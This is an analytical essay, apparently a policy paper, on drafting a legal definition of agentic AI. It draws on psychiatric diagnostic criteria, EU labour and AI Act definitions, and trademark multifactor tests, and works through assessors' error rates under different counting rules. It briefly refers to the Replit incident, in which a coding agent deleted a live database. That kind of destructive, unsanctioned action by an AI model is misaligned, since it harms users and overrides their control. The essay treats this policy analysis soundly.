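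In *The Forensic Risks of DSM-V and How to Avoid Them* (2010), Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for DSM-IV, describes a one-word edit that had serious consequences. The editors changed an "and" to an "or" in the definition of paraphilia, a category of sexual disorders, thinking the change was trivial. Some people read the new wording to mean that committing rape was enough, by itself, to support a diagnosis of mental disorder. This mattered because many American states allow courts to confine sexually violent offenders indefinitely after their prison terms if they have a mental abnormality that affects their control over their behaviour. The misreading helped keep rapists in psychiatric confinement under these laws.

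Frances accepts that there are plausible arguments on both sides of that policy, but complains that nobody on the task force had meant to decide it. The task force had even recruited forensic experts to check every word of the criteria, and for years it believed the check had worked. Frances blames a difference in purpose. The task force wrote the DSM for clinical work, research and teaching, whereas lawyers search each phrase for meanings that the task force never considered.

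Psychiatric diagnosis also calls for more discretion than a criminal statute. In *Use of the Manual* (2022), the American Psychiatric Association tells clinicians not to apply the criteria in "a rigid cookbook fashion". A clinician may diagnose someone who falls just short of the full criteria if the symptoms are persistent and severe. This discretion makes sense when the result is treatment, but it would be unfair in a criminal statute, because a developer has to be able to tell in advance whether owning a system is a crime. Legal drafters therefore have to spell out in the text what the DSM leaves to trained judgement.

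A warning alongside a definition is probably too weak to prevent misuse. Psychiatry had such a warning and courts still made mistakes, and legislators borrowed the 2018 definition of AI even though the words "In this section" limited its scope. It would be more useful to review a definition each time someone attaches a new duty to it, especially if the reviewers include people who might want to exploit the wording.

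### How psychiatrists test a diagnosis

In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), Robins and Guze proposed the tests that psychiatrists now call "validators". The tests are based on the idea that a list of symptoms cannot show by itself that a diagnosis is valid, so researchers also need other evidence, such as laboratory findings, the later course of the illness and how often patients' relatives have it too.

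Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. Some patients with that diagnosis recovered well and others did not. Follow-up and family studies separated the two groups, and Robins and Guze concluded that the patients who did well had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. DSM-III later adopted a similar distinction, between schizophrenia and schizophreniform disorder.

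Kendell and Jablensky think this reasoning assumes too much. A disorder that is common among patients' relatives might be a distinct disease, but the same pattern would appear if people varied by degree and the tendency ran in families. They propose that a diagnosis resting on symptoms is valid only if there is a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning that few people fall between it and neighbouring disorders or normal health. Most attempts to find such gaps had failed by 2003, although they add that few researchers had done the right kind of study. They conclude that even schizophrenia cannot yet count as valid by this standard.

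Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, had a looser standard. He considered a diagnosis valid to the extent that its defining features gave useful information "not contained in the definition". Kendell and Jablensky would call that utility rather than validity. It is the better standard for a law, because a regulator needs the label to give information about a system beyond the criteria it met, even if many products fall between chatbots and agents.

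### Did DSM-III give up validity for reliability?

Nancy Andreasen, who served on the DSM-III task force, later complained that "validity has been sacrificed to achieve reliability". In Andreasen's account, the criteria were meant as "gatekeepers", the minimum needed for a diagnosis, but students came to learn them as if they fully described the illness. Andreasen thought researchers had gained a common set of names, "but probably the wrong one".

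Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo make a harsher version of the charge in *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). By their count, psychiatrists had 14 valid diagnoses in the 1970s and DSM-III expanded these to 292, so the 278 it added were invalid. "Unvalidated" would be fairer, since a diagnosis nobody has tested may still turn out to be valid. DSM-III openly said that most of its criteria rested on clinical judgement and that many were expected to change with further study.

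Their defence was that shared criteria had to come first. A researcher cannot follow up patients with schizophrenia, or study their relatives, if doctors in New York and London give that diagnosis to different kinds of patients. This seems right, and it weakens the case for Andreasen's word "sacrificed". Nobody has shown that the vague categories used before 1980 were more valid than the ones that replaced them.

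The expected revisions mostly did not happen. Ghaemi and Ruffalo say that the leaders of DSM-IV and DSM-5 refused to make major changes. Meanwhile, funders and journal editors pressed researchers to choose their subjects by the official definitions. As Montero-Espinoza explains, psychiatrists therefore kept collecting data with the old classification, even though they needed new data to build a better one. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called this an "epistemic prison".

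The same thing could easily happen with a definition of agentic AI. Legislators might reasonably begin with criteria that assessors can agree on and plan to check later whether these pick out the right systems. But if developers have to report incidents only for systems that meet the definition, the regulator will learn almost nothing about the systems outside it. By the time anyone suspects that the definition covers the wrong systems, companies will have built their compliance work around it. The statute should therefore set a date for review and provide for collecting some data on systems it does not cover.

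### A follow-up study for agentic AI

Suppose a regulator follows 1,000 AI systems for a year. Of these, 200 meet the definition, and 30 of the 200 cause a serious incident, a rate of 15%. To learn whether the definition helps predict serious incidents, the regulator has to compare that rate with the rate among the other 800 systems. If 24 of the 800 cause one, their rate is 3%, so systems that meet the definition are five times as likely to cause a serious incident. If 120 of them do, the rate is 15% in both groups, and the definition doesn't help predict which systems will cause one.

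Even the fivefold difference would need checking. If only the covered systems have to report incidents, they will look more dangerous than the rest because people are watching them more closely. The opposite error can appear once the law takes effect, because a licensing rule that works will make covered systems safer, and the definition will then seem less predictive than it was. Doctors face a similar difficulty when they judge a diagnosis by the outcomes of patients they have treated. The cleanest comparison would use data from before the law takes effect, or from places that have no such law.

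The regulator should also compare the full list with its best single criterion. If permission to change a live database predicts data losses as well as a five-item definition that includes it, the other four items only add work. A list can also predict an outcome because one of its criteria has that outcome built into it. Kendell and Jablensky point out that DSM-IV schizophrenia predicts a long illness largely because the definition already requires some chronicity. Similarly, a definition of agentic AI that required past incidents would predict further incidents without showing that autonomy or planning were related to them.

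Some duties should be judged by measures other than incidents. A licensing rule is worthwhile if reviewers find faults that developers then fix, and an inventory is worthwhile if officials use it to find systems they would otherwise have missed. A ban is the hardest to test because nobody can observe what the banned system would have done, so the evidence has to come beforehand, from controlled tests or from incidents involving similar systems.

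### The case for leaving agency undefined

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by not defining agentic AI at all. In the closing chapter of *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Nicholas Garcia argues that AI makes many risks larger or harder to see but rarely creates new ones. Discrimination, deception and unsafe products are all older than AI, and a law that prohibits them directly will still apply when the technology changes. Garcia also treats the difficulty of defining AI as evidence that it is not a stable category. Drafters already use companion terms to assign legal duties, and sometimes those terms could be enough without a definition of agentic AI.

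Two cases support this view. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes a task force that New York City created in 2017 on the city's use of automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems needed oversight. In Britain in 2020, regulators used an algorithm to set school grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and the uproar led senior civil servants to resign. A law that covered only agentic AI would not have applied to this algorithm, which relied on decades-old statistical methods and had no agency in any ordinary sense.

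The argument applies well to the Replit incident. A rule against giving software the power to delete a live database that has no tested backup would cover both the coding agent and an ordinary script that could do the same damage. Assessors would not have to decide whether either one "plans".

However, rules about harm work best after the harm has happened. O'Shaughnessy suggests that liability rules can sometimes avoid the need for a precise definition, but liability is a poor remedy when the damage is irreversible or the responsible company cannot pay. Testing, licensing and inventories have to begin before any harm occurs, so lawmakers must specify in advance which systems these requirements cover. Garcia accepts that definitions are often unavoidable.

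Rules about actions also raise some of the same questions. "Software that spends money without a person's approval" avoids the word "agentic", but an assessor still has to decide what counts as approval. The phrase is itself a definition with two criteria, and a good one for a law about payments. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a middle route for defence agencies, which is to classify each system by its role in an organisation's work, what it may start without approval and who is accountable for its actions. This still requires definitions, but they describe how people use a system and are closer to what a regulator wants to control.

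For most familiar harms, the case against defining agency seems stronger. A drafter can check this by first writing the duty without mentioning agency. If that version covers the right systems, the definition is unnecessary. If it also covers thousands of harmless scripts, or if the risk comes from a combination of abilities that no single action captures, a list of criteria may be worthwhile.

### Where the comparison with psychiatry breaks down

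AI systems are in some ways much easier to study than patients. Two assessors can test identical copies of a system with the same task and permissions, and repeat the test a hundred times, whereas two psychiatrists who interview the same patient on different days may hear different things. Engineers can also remove one feature at a time, such as memory or access to tools, and see whether the dangerous behaviour stops, which psychiatrists cannot do with symptoms.

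This advantage is smaller for systems already in use. A customer may connect an agent to accounts and databases that the test did not include, so the same model can behave differently in the laboratory and at work. CSIS similarly argues that a system's agency within an organisation depends partly on the organisation's procedures and on what staff allow the system to do.

A larger problem is that AI products change quickly. The follow-up studies that Robins and Guze wanted can take years, which is workable for schizophrenia because the disorder will still exist when they finish. ChatGPT gained web browsing, memory and connections to other companies' applications in little more than two years, so a five-year study of "ChatGPT" would have covered several quite different products under one name. A regulator would have to follow particular versions or uses and accept shorter studies.

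Developers also choose what their systems can do, and they have a stake in how those systems are labeled. CSIS compared how leading firms describe AI agents and found that autonomy was the only feature they all required, though they disagreed about what it meant. Vendors can call simple automation an "agent" to sell it, or call a powerful system an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny. Patients and defendants can have a stake in a diagnosis too, as the disputes over autism and hypersexual disorder showed. But patients have less direct control over their symptoms than developers have over a system's features, which they can remove to escape a definition.

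The main difference is that a legislature can stipulate a category, whereas psychiatrists usually want a diagnosis to track a condition that exists whether or not anyone has named it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations can work in law even if there is no natural gap at that number. Medicine sometimes draws lines this way too. Kendell and Jablensky note that blood pressure varies continuously, so doctors have to choose on practical grounds where hypertension begins.

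The complaint that DSM categories are not real diseases therefore matters little for a legal definition of agentic AI. The complaint that a label gives too little useful information still applies, because a statutory duty makes sense only if the systems it covers need it more than others do. Psychiatry's evidence about how people use lists should be the most applicable, because an assessor judging whether five criteria are present faces much the same difficulties whether scientists discovered the category or a legislature invented it.

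## Choosing how many criteria must be met

Once a drafter knows what a definition is for, the next decision is how many criteria a system must meet. Assessors will sometimes misjudge a criterion, and how much harm that does depends on the counting rule. This is easier to see on a short, invented list than on a real bill. In the sample list below, which serves only as a teaching example, a system counts as agentic AI if it meets at least three of five criteria:

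- **A.** It pursues a goal over many steps without new instructions.
- **B.** It selects and uses outside tools.
- **C.** It changes things outside its session, such as payments, accounts or running code.
- **D.** It keeps memory across sessions.
- **E.** It starts or directs other agents.

An agent that watches air fares and buys a ticket with its user's card qualifies because it meets A, B and C, but a chatbot that searches the web and remembers its user's name does not qualify, since it meets only B and D.

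### How mistakes on single criteria add up

An assessor can mark a criterion as present when it is absent (a false positive) or overlook one that is present (a miss). Suppose that assessors make false positives on 5% of absent criteria and miss 10% of present ones. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake on one criterion doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another.

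An any-of rule with six criteria, the same number as in the Sanders and Casar bill's list of precursor traits, excludes a system that has none of them only if the assessor gets all six right. The chance of that is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the rule wrongly includes 26% of such systems. Under an all-of rule with three criteria, the chance that the assessor finds all three in a system that has them is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the rule wrongly excludes 27% of such systems. Adding criteria raises both error rates.

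The sample list does much better on clear cases. It wrongly includes a system that meets none of the criteria only if the assessor makes at least three false positives. The chance of false positives on three particular criteria and correct answers on the other two is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00011. There are ten ways to choose three criteria from five, so the chance of exactly three false positives is about 0.1%, and the chance of four or five adds almost nothing. Similarly, the list wrongly excludes a system that meets all five criteria only if the assessor misses at least three, which happens about 0.9% of the time. With the same five criteria, an any-of rule would wrongly include 23% of the systems that meet none, and an all-of rule would wrongly exclude 41% of the systems that meet all five.

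The sample list is unreliable for a system that meets exactly three criteria. The assessor finds all three with a probability of 0.729. The assessor can also miss one but still count three because of a false positive on one of the two absent criteria, which adds about 0.024. The assessor therefore includes the system about 75% of the time and wrongly excludes it about 25% of the time. Two assessors working separately both include it with probability 0.753², or 0.567, and both exclude it with probability 0.247², or 0.061, so they agree only about 63% of the time.

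| Criteria the system really meets | Correct result | Chance of the wrong result | Chance that two assessors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Out | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 1 | Out | 1.3% | 97% |
| 2 | Out | 12% | 79% |
| 3 | In | 25% | 63% |
| 4 | In | 5% | 91% |
| 5 | In | 0.9% | 98% |

A some-of rule therefore moves mistakes to the middle of the range more than it removes them. Whether that helps depends on which systems are on the market. Suppose a regulator has to sort 10,000 ordinary programs that meet none of the criteria and 100 agents that meet all five. An any-of rule would wrongly label about 2,260 of the programs as agentic, and the three-of-five rule about 12. But if the agents each met exactly three criteria, the three-of-five rule would miss about 25 of them.

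### When mistakes come together

In practice, mistakes are often not independent. If a brochure calls a product "fully autonomous", an assessor may wrongly mark A, C and E as met. If the product is tested on a machine with no accounts attached, the assessor may miss both B and C.

In the extreme case, one misleading source causes every mistake, so the assessor gets all the absent criteria wrong or none of them, and the same is true of the criteria that are present. This makes the simple rules more accurate. Wrong inclusions under the six-item any-of rule fall from 26% to 5%, and wrong exclusions under the three-item all-of rule fall from 27% to 10%. The sample list becomes less accurate on clear cases, because its accuracy there depended on three separate mistakes being unlikely. It wrongly includes 5% of systems that meet no criteria, up from 0.1%, and misses 10% of those that meet all five,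 up from 0.9%. Even if only half of the false positives on each criterion have a shared cause, it wrongly includes about 2.5% of systems that meet none, roughly twenty times as many as before.

A long list therefore gives much less protection against error if an assessor fills it in from one document. It would be better to check different criteria against different evidence, such as activity logs for C and a hands-on test for A. Similarly, two assessors who rely on the same brochure may agree and both be wrong.

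Criteria can also overlap even when nobody makes a mistake. Under the sample list, a program that starts another agent meets E. Starting that agent often involves calling an outside tool, which meets B, and starting code that runs outside the program's session, which meets C. One ability can then satisfy the three-of-five rule. A drafter could fix this by merging the overlapping criteria or by stating that a single action counts toward only one criterion.

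### A some-of rule in a draft European law

The European Union nearly adopted a some-of rule in a labour law. Many delivery and taxi apps treat their workers as self-employed. In December 2021 the European Commission proposed presuming that a worker was an employee if the app met at least two of five criteria showing control over the work. The company could then try to prove otherwise.

National governments argued for two years about how many criteria an app had to meet. The Czech government, which chaired the talks in late 2022, worried that some combinations were too weak. According to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of the EU Council restricts how presumption of employment is triggered for digital platform workers*, the government first proposed that the presumption of employment should not automatically apply if an app met only the first two criteria, which were limiting pay and imposing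 certain rules on the worker.

According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Czech draft split the criterion on limits to a worker's freedom to choose hours, refuse tasks or use a substitute into three, to make it clearer. This lengthened the list from five criteria to seven, and the draft raised the number required from two to three.

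ETF, a transport workers' federation, complained in *Council breakthrough important step forward in process* that the new threshold of three criteria out of seven was harder to meet than the old one of two out of five. This is true for some apps but not for others. An app that limits pay and restricts working hours meets two criteria on either list, so it qualified under the old rule but not under the new one. An app that only restricts workers' hours, their freedom to refuse work and their use of substitutes met one criterion on the old list but meets three on the new one, so it now qualifies. Rewording a list can therefore change what qualifies as much as changing the required number does, and comparing 2/5 with 3/7 reveals very little.

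Estonia wanted to require four. In its comments in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a later paper with the same title, it objected that the first three criteria were "broad and easily fulfilled" by other kinds of service contract. If nearly every contract meets those three, a three-of-seven rule covers nearly everyone, and a four-of-seven rule in effect requires at least one of the remaining four. A drafter with this problem could raise the count, as Estonia suggested, but deleting or tightening the easy criteria would be simpler.

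The governments eventually dropped the list. According to Baker McKenzie's *European Union Platform Workers Directive goes ahead*, the agreed text presumes employment when facts indicate "control and direction" under national law. Letting each country decide what counts as control avoided the argument over how many criteria to require, but it also means the three-of-seven rule will not be tested in practice.

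### When to require a core

Suppose a voice assistant orders detergent whenever its owner asks. It chooses a shop's ordering tool (B), makes a payment (C) and remembers the owner's address (D), so it qualifies under the sample list even though it pursues nothing on its own. Requiring four criteria would exclude both the voice assistant and the agent that buys air tickets. Requiring criterion A plus any two others would exclude the voice assistant but keep the ticket agent.

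A required core makes sense when the duty has little point without a particular feature. For a law about unauthorised payments, that feature would be C, because a system that cannot change anything outside its session cannot spend money. A core makes less sense when different features can lead to the same harm. An agent might leak private data because it remembers too much or because it passes data to other agents. Making either feature compulsory would exclude agents that have only the other.

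A core also has a drawback, because other evidence can no longer make up for a mistake in judging it. If A is compulsory, a system with all five criteria qualifies only if the assessor finds A, with a probability of 0.9, and at least two of the other four, with a probability of 0.996. The rule then misses about 10% of these systems, compared with 0.9% when A is optional. If assessors missed A only 1% of the time, the rule would miss 1.4% of them. So the core should be something that assessors can judge unusually well. That is a problem for A, since people can easily disagree about what counts as "many steps" or a "new instruction". C is a better candidate because payments and account changes usually leave records.

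The rule for major depression has a less strict core requirement, which either depressed mood or loss of interest can meet. A drafter could similarly require that the three criteria include A or C. The rule would then miss only about 1.6% of systems with all five criteria, because the assessor would have to overlook both A and C to find the core requirement unmet. But on such a short list, this requirement excludes only one set of three (B, D and E), so the voice assistant would again count as agentic.

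### Lists that a judge weighs as a whole

Some laws list factors without saying how many are enough, as the EU AI Act's Annex XIII does. American trademark law has used such lists for decades. To decide whether one company's trademark is likely to confuse another's customers, a court considers factors such as how similar the marks are, how closely related the products are and whether the defendant meant to mislead people. The lists vary by region, from six factors to thirteen. Some factors were added almost by accident. Product quality, for example, became a factor because the defendant in one influential case pointed to the high standards of its business, and courts have questioned its relevance to confusion ever since.

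*An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (Beebe, 2006) used 331 federal trial court opinions from 2000 to 2004 to test the courts' frequent claim that no single factor decides a case. Among 192 opinions from preliminary injunctions and trials without a jury, the similarity of the marks alone correctly classified 90% of the outcomes. Adding the closeness of the products raised this to 96%. No plaintiff won without a finding that the marks were similar. When the court found that the defendant intended to confuse people, the plaintiff won 65 times out of 67.

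The remaining factors tended to agree with the result, a pattern Beebe calls "stampeding". In more than a third of the preliminary injunctions where the court found likely confusion, every factor it considered supported that finding. Beebe thinks judges decide the case on a few factors and then adjust their view of the others to fit. They cannot leave the others out, because in most regions an appeals court may send back an opinion that skips a factor. Beebe doesn't consider the shortcut irrational, since people often make good decisions from a few strong clues.

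It is hard to know how much of this pattern comes from judges adjusting their findings. Similar marks on similar products may be more likely to cause actual confusion, so some factors should agree. The winning side won fewer factors than the losing side in only 18 of the 287 opinions that decided the issue, so a simple majority count would also have predicted most outcomes.

Newer studies have found much the same. Lim (2022), in *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, identifies three factors that can guide judges: similar marks, competing products and evidence of actual confusion. Reichert (2026), in *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, studied over 4,000 decisions by the federal board that hears disputes over trademark registration, which uses a thirteen-factor test. A rule that predicts confusion when the marks are similar and the products are related, and no confusion otherwise, matched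 the board's result in 99.55% of 4,651 comparisons between marks. A statistical model using only those two factors was right 99.46% of the time. Adding the other eleven lowered this to 99.18%, because the larger model also fitted chance patterns that did not carry over to other cases.

In an earlier version of Reichert's paper, which has slightly different totals, the board found confusion in 3,386 of the 3,405 comparisons where both factors favoured it, but in only 4 of the 1,075 where just one did. In effect, the board was applying an all-of rule with two criteria, although it described the test as a balance of thirteen.

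These figures probably overstate how predictable the cases were in advance. Both studies took their findings on each factor from the opinions in which judges announced the results. A judge who had already decided that customers would be confused might describe the marks as more similar than they were. Reichert also used a language model to score the factors from whole opinions, so the outcome could have influenced its scores. A better test would have people score the marks and products before they knew who had won.

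The minor factors sometimes mattered, too. The board found likely confusion between Trek bicycles and Trek snack bars, although the products were quite different, because shoppers might see the bars in bicycle shops and assume a connection. A strict two-factor rule would give the wrong result in that case. Still, companies have to prepare evidence on every factor in case it matters, and Reichert estimates that a single survey of consumer confusion costs between $30,000 and $150,000.

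For AI, this suggests that an official asked to weigh ten signs of agency may rely on only two or three, leaving developers to guess which. It would be fairer to find out which criteria decide the cases and write those into the rule. The drafter could add a narrow exception for unusual cases and require the official to give reasons for using it.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

An umbrella term works well with a short list of requirements that must all be met, provided that each one is broad. The July text of SB 1106 has this form. An assessor has fewer chances to miss something with two broad requirements than with five narrow ones.

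An any-of rule suits a duty for which each criterion is a sufficient reason by itself, such as a ban on catastrophic abilities, but it requires extremely accurate assessment. To keep wrong inclusions below 1% with six criteria, assessors could wrongly find each criterion met only about once in 600 judgements. A legislature could instead require a second, independent assessor to confirm each criterion before it counts. With the 5% error rate used above, this would reduce wrong inclusions from 26% to about 1.5%. However, it would also miss a system with exactly one banned trait about 19% of the time instead of 8%, so better tests would be preferable to a second opinion if anyone can design them.

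If the danger comes only from a combination of features, a rule that requires all of them is more suitable. For example, a licensing law might cover systems that can both find security flaws and break into other people's computers without approval. Such a rule should list only the features that the harm requires, since each extra one gives an assessor another chance to miss a dangerous system.

A some-of rule is most useful for duties such as incident reporting, where the systems that need watching vary a lot and a mistake usually does little harm. It is less suitable for criminal penalties, because the result for a borderline system depends too much on who assesses it. If a legislature uses one for licensing anyway, it should add core criteria that assessors can check from records, and offer a second assessment to developers whose systems score close to the cut-off, where most mistakes will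 occur.

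## Writing criteria that different assessors can apply

The error rates used for the sample list were assumptions. How often assessors make mistakes depends heavily on the wording of each criterion. An assessor who reads "acts autonomously" has to decide what to look for, how much of it is enough, over what period and in which records. They also have to decide whether the words apply to a language model or to the finished product. Two careful assessors can make these choices differently and reach different results.

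A usable criterion specifies an observable sign, a threshold, a time window, a source of evidence and a unit of assessment (the thing the assessor is judging), so that assessors don't each choose their own. The DSM's criterion of depressed mood specifies most of these, including a threshold ("most of the day") and a time window (two weeks).

The time period a criterion covers can by itself determine whether someone meets it. Montero-Espinoza compares two standard questionnaires for anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things. The Chapman scales cover lifelong traits, with items such as "I have always had a number of favorite foods". The Snaith-Hamilton scale covers the present, for example whether the person would enjoy a favourite meal. Someone who loved food until falling ill last month could therefore have anhedonia on the Snaith-Hamilton scale but not on the Chapman scales. Chapman and colleagues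 chose their wording to exclude the passing kind of anhedonia found in depression. Neither questionnaire is wrong, but a rule that only named "anhedonia" would leave assessors to choose which period to consider.

Thresholds are often vaguer. According to *DSM-IV Diagnostic Criterion for Clinical Significance*, almost half of the criteria sets in DSM-IV require "clinically significant distress or impairment", a phrase meant to keep people who are not ill from being diagnosed. It implies that some distress is too mild to count but does not specify how much is enough.

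### The EU's definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem in defining its scope. Apart from its rules on general-purpose models, the Act applies only to "AI systems", so developers have to know whether their products qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements and explain each.

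Villalobos-Quesada (2026), in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, turned the seven elements into yes-or-no questions, each with room for an explanation, and tried them on SPIDeRR, a real tool that estimates a person's chance of having certain rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire about symptoms such as joint pain and morning stiffness. SPIDeRR uses logistic regression, a common statistical method that gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. A computer learned the weights from earlier patients' data, but they are now fixed, and a person could calculate the probability by hand.

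| Element | How much it excludes | SPIDeRR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Almost nothing, since all software does | Yes |
| Operates with "varying levels of autonomy" | Unclear, with no minimum level | Yes in training, no in use |
| "May" adapt after release | Nothing, since adapting is optional | No |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Almost nothing, since either kind is enough | Yes |
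| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Some simple software, but the necessary degree is unclear | Yes in training, very little or none in use |
| Has outputs "such as" predictions or decisions | Almost nothing, since the list only gives examples | Yes |
| Has outputs that "can influence" an environment | Almost nothing, since possible influence is enough | Yes |

A spell-checker or a tax calculator built entirely on human-written rules also runs on a machine, has an objective and produces outputs that can influence something. Assessors therefore have to rely almost entirely on autonomy and inference to distinguish AI from other software.

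The European Commission requires "some reasonable degree" of independence, which excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand. But it accepts a system that produces an output by itself after a person has typed in the data. On that reading, a pocket calculator has enough autonomy, and so does SPIDeRR. Villalobos-Quesada answered "no" for SPIDeRR in use because a patient or doctor has to start each calculation. However, the question was whether the system "initiates or executes" any process without human intervention, and SPIDeRR executes the calculation alone. A drafter could avoid this disagreement by asking only whether the system starts the process, or only whether it carries the process out.

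Whether SPIDeRR meets the Act's inference criterion may depend on whether assessors consider how it was built or how it runs. Its weights were learned from data, which is the kind of learning that the Act treats as inference, but the finished tool only applies a fixed formula. The Commission's guidelines support considering how it was built, although one could argue that the finished tool matters more because the Act regulates products that people sell or use. The guidelines link the words "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase, and they do not require every element to be present both when developers build a system and when people use it.

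Villalobos-Quesada could not reach a firm conclusion about SPIDeRR, and partly blames the lack of guidance on how the seven elements combine. This seems only partly right, because the Commission does call autonomy necessary, inference indispensable and adaptation optional. A system that clearly lacked autonomy would therefore fall outside the definition, however many other elements it met. The main gaps in the guidance are how much autonomy and inference a system needs, and when it needs them.

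The Commission also gave examples to help, but one of them made matters worse. It exempts systems used to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the exemption excluded systems based on logistic regression from the definition, while *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2025) held that logistic regression is included. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the exemption probably covers only software that makes such calculations faster, and not the regression itself. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) found no obvious logic in which examples were included and which were excluded. The Commission also exempts systems that perform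 no better than a "basic statistical learning rule" would, but it does not say how to measure performance.

Examples can help an assessor, but they cannot replace a threshold. Developers who are unsure may treat simple statistical tools as AI to be safe, and Villalobos-Quesada has already seen this in academic research. There is still some time to fix this before the heaviest duties begin. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and officials promise in the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update them in light of practical experience.

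A clearer definition would still not separate agents from other AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents meet every element of the Act's definition. According to the paper, lawmakers deliberately did not define agents separately, because they wanted wording that would not need changing whenever the technology did.

### Criteria that bundle, overlap or differ in weight

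Even clear criteria can work badly as a list, for example when one criterion combines several alternatives. The weight criterion for depression and the "act in the world" requirement in the July text of SB 1106 both do this. Combining alternatives is reasonable if they matter equally under the law, but the assessor should still record which one was present so that others can later check whether they did matter equally.

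Psychiatric criteria can overlap, as B, C and E do in the sample list. Insomnia often causes fatigue and poor concentration, so a month of bad sleep can produce three symptoms of depression. Medical Xpress (2009) reported a study of more than 2,500 people in which a shorter list of depression criteria agreed with the full DSM-IV list in over 95% of cases, which suggests that some criteria added little. However, nearly half of the participants were candidates for weight-loss surgery, and many of those candidates were probably not depressed by any definition. Two lists can easily agree about people who have few symptoms, so the figure is weaker evidence about borderline patients.

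A different difficulty is that one criterion may reveal much more than another. Psychologists study this with item response theory, a statistical method that they also use to analyse exams. A teacher learns little from a question that strong and weak students answer correctly about equally often, and much more from one that mainly strong students get right. Applied to a diagnosis, the method assumes that people differ along a single hidden scale of severity. It then estimates how the chance of meeting each criterion rises along that scale. The version with two numbers per criterion uses this formula:

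P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a person meets the criterion and θ is the person's severity. The number *b* is the severity at which half of people meet the criterion, and *a* is how sharply the chance rises around that point. If *a* is 1, a person one unit above *b* meets the criterion 73% of the time and a person one unit below it 27% of the time. If *a* is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the criterion separates the two people much better.

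Some real criteria are met much more often than others. *Clinical characteristics and drinking patterns among treatment‐seeking patients with alcohol use disorder*, a Japanese study, found that 90% of patients drank more or for longer than they intended, but only 59% had failed to meet major obligations at work, school or home. Failure to meet obligations probably has a higher *b*, because it usually appears when the disorder is more severe.

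In *When Less Is More*, Cooper and Balsis (2009) applied the method to survey data on 41,227 people, for a disorder whose diagnosis requires four criteria. Many combinations of three criteria indicated a more severe condition than some combinations of four. The DSM's rule could therefore diagnose one person but not another who is sicker.

This happens because, in the two-number model, the estimate of someone's severity depends on the sum of the *a* values for the criteria they meet. Three criteria with high *a* values can therefore outweigh four with low ones. A criterion does not get extra weight just for being rare.

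The sample list could have the same fault. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 2.4 each for pursuing a goal (A) and changing things outside the session (C), 0.8 for using tools (B), 0.6 for memory (D) and 1.0 for directing other agents (E). A program that runs a building's heating for weeks through one fixed connection meets A and C, which total 4.8. A chatbot that searches the web, remembers its user and starts a second chatbot to summarise the results meets B, D and E, which total 2.4. The three-of-five rule would include the chatbot and exclude the heating program, even though the heating program is more agentic under the model.

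The method estimates severity from the criteria themselves, so it cannot show that the hidden scale matters in practice. *Diagnostic Criteria for Identifying Individuals at High Risk of Progression* offers some evidence that it does. In data on 15,928 people, those who met the more severe criteria for alcohol use disorder were twice as likely to progress from a mild or moderate disorder to a severe one, even after the researchers accounted for how many criteria each person met. This evidence is not fully independent, because DSM-5 also defines a severe disorder by counting criteria. *Limits of Current Approaches to Diagnosis Severity Based on Criterion Counts* questions another assumption behind counting, that the effects of criteria simply add up.

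It is also doubtful that agency has a single scale. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a robot that is highly autonomous on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public place. A regulator would need assessments of many systems to estimate the *a* values and check whether one scale fits. Until those assessments exist, a drafter can at least remove any criterion that seems much less important than the others, since each criterion counts equally.

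### Capability, configuration and conduct

A drafter also has to choose whether a criterion refers to what a model could do, what a product lets it do or what it has done. Suppose a company builds a customer-service product on a language model that can operate payment software, but gives the product read-only access to accounts. The model is capable of making payments, the product's configuration prevents it from doing so, and the logs show none. Whether the product meets criterion C depends on which of these the assessor examines.

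The June text of SB 1106 covered AI "capable of" certain actions, which leaves unclear whether an assessor should test the underlying model or the product after its developer has switched some features off. The DSM is clearer. A patient meets a criterion for depression only if the symptom has occurred, and a tendency to develop it is not enough.

The best basis for a criterion depends on the duty. A ban on helping people build biological weapons should be based on capability, because someone who obtains the model could remove the product's restrictions. A licensing rule can be based on configuration, which a reviewer can inspect before launch. Conduct is a good basis for incident reporting but a poor one for any duty that begins before release, when there is no record of use.

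Capability is also a poor measure of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites an argument by Feng and colleagues that designers can set autonomy separately from capability. A developer can make a very capable model ask for approval at every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised, so assessors can't judge a system's autonomy from its benchmark scores.

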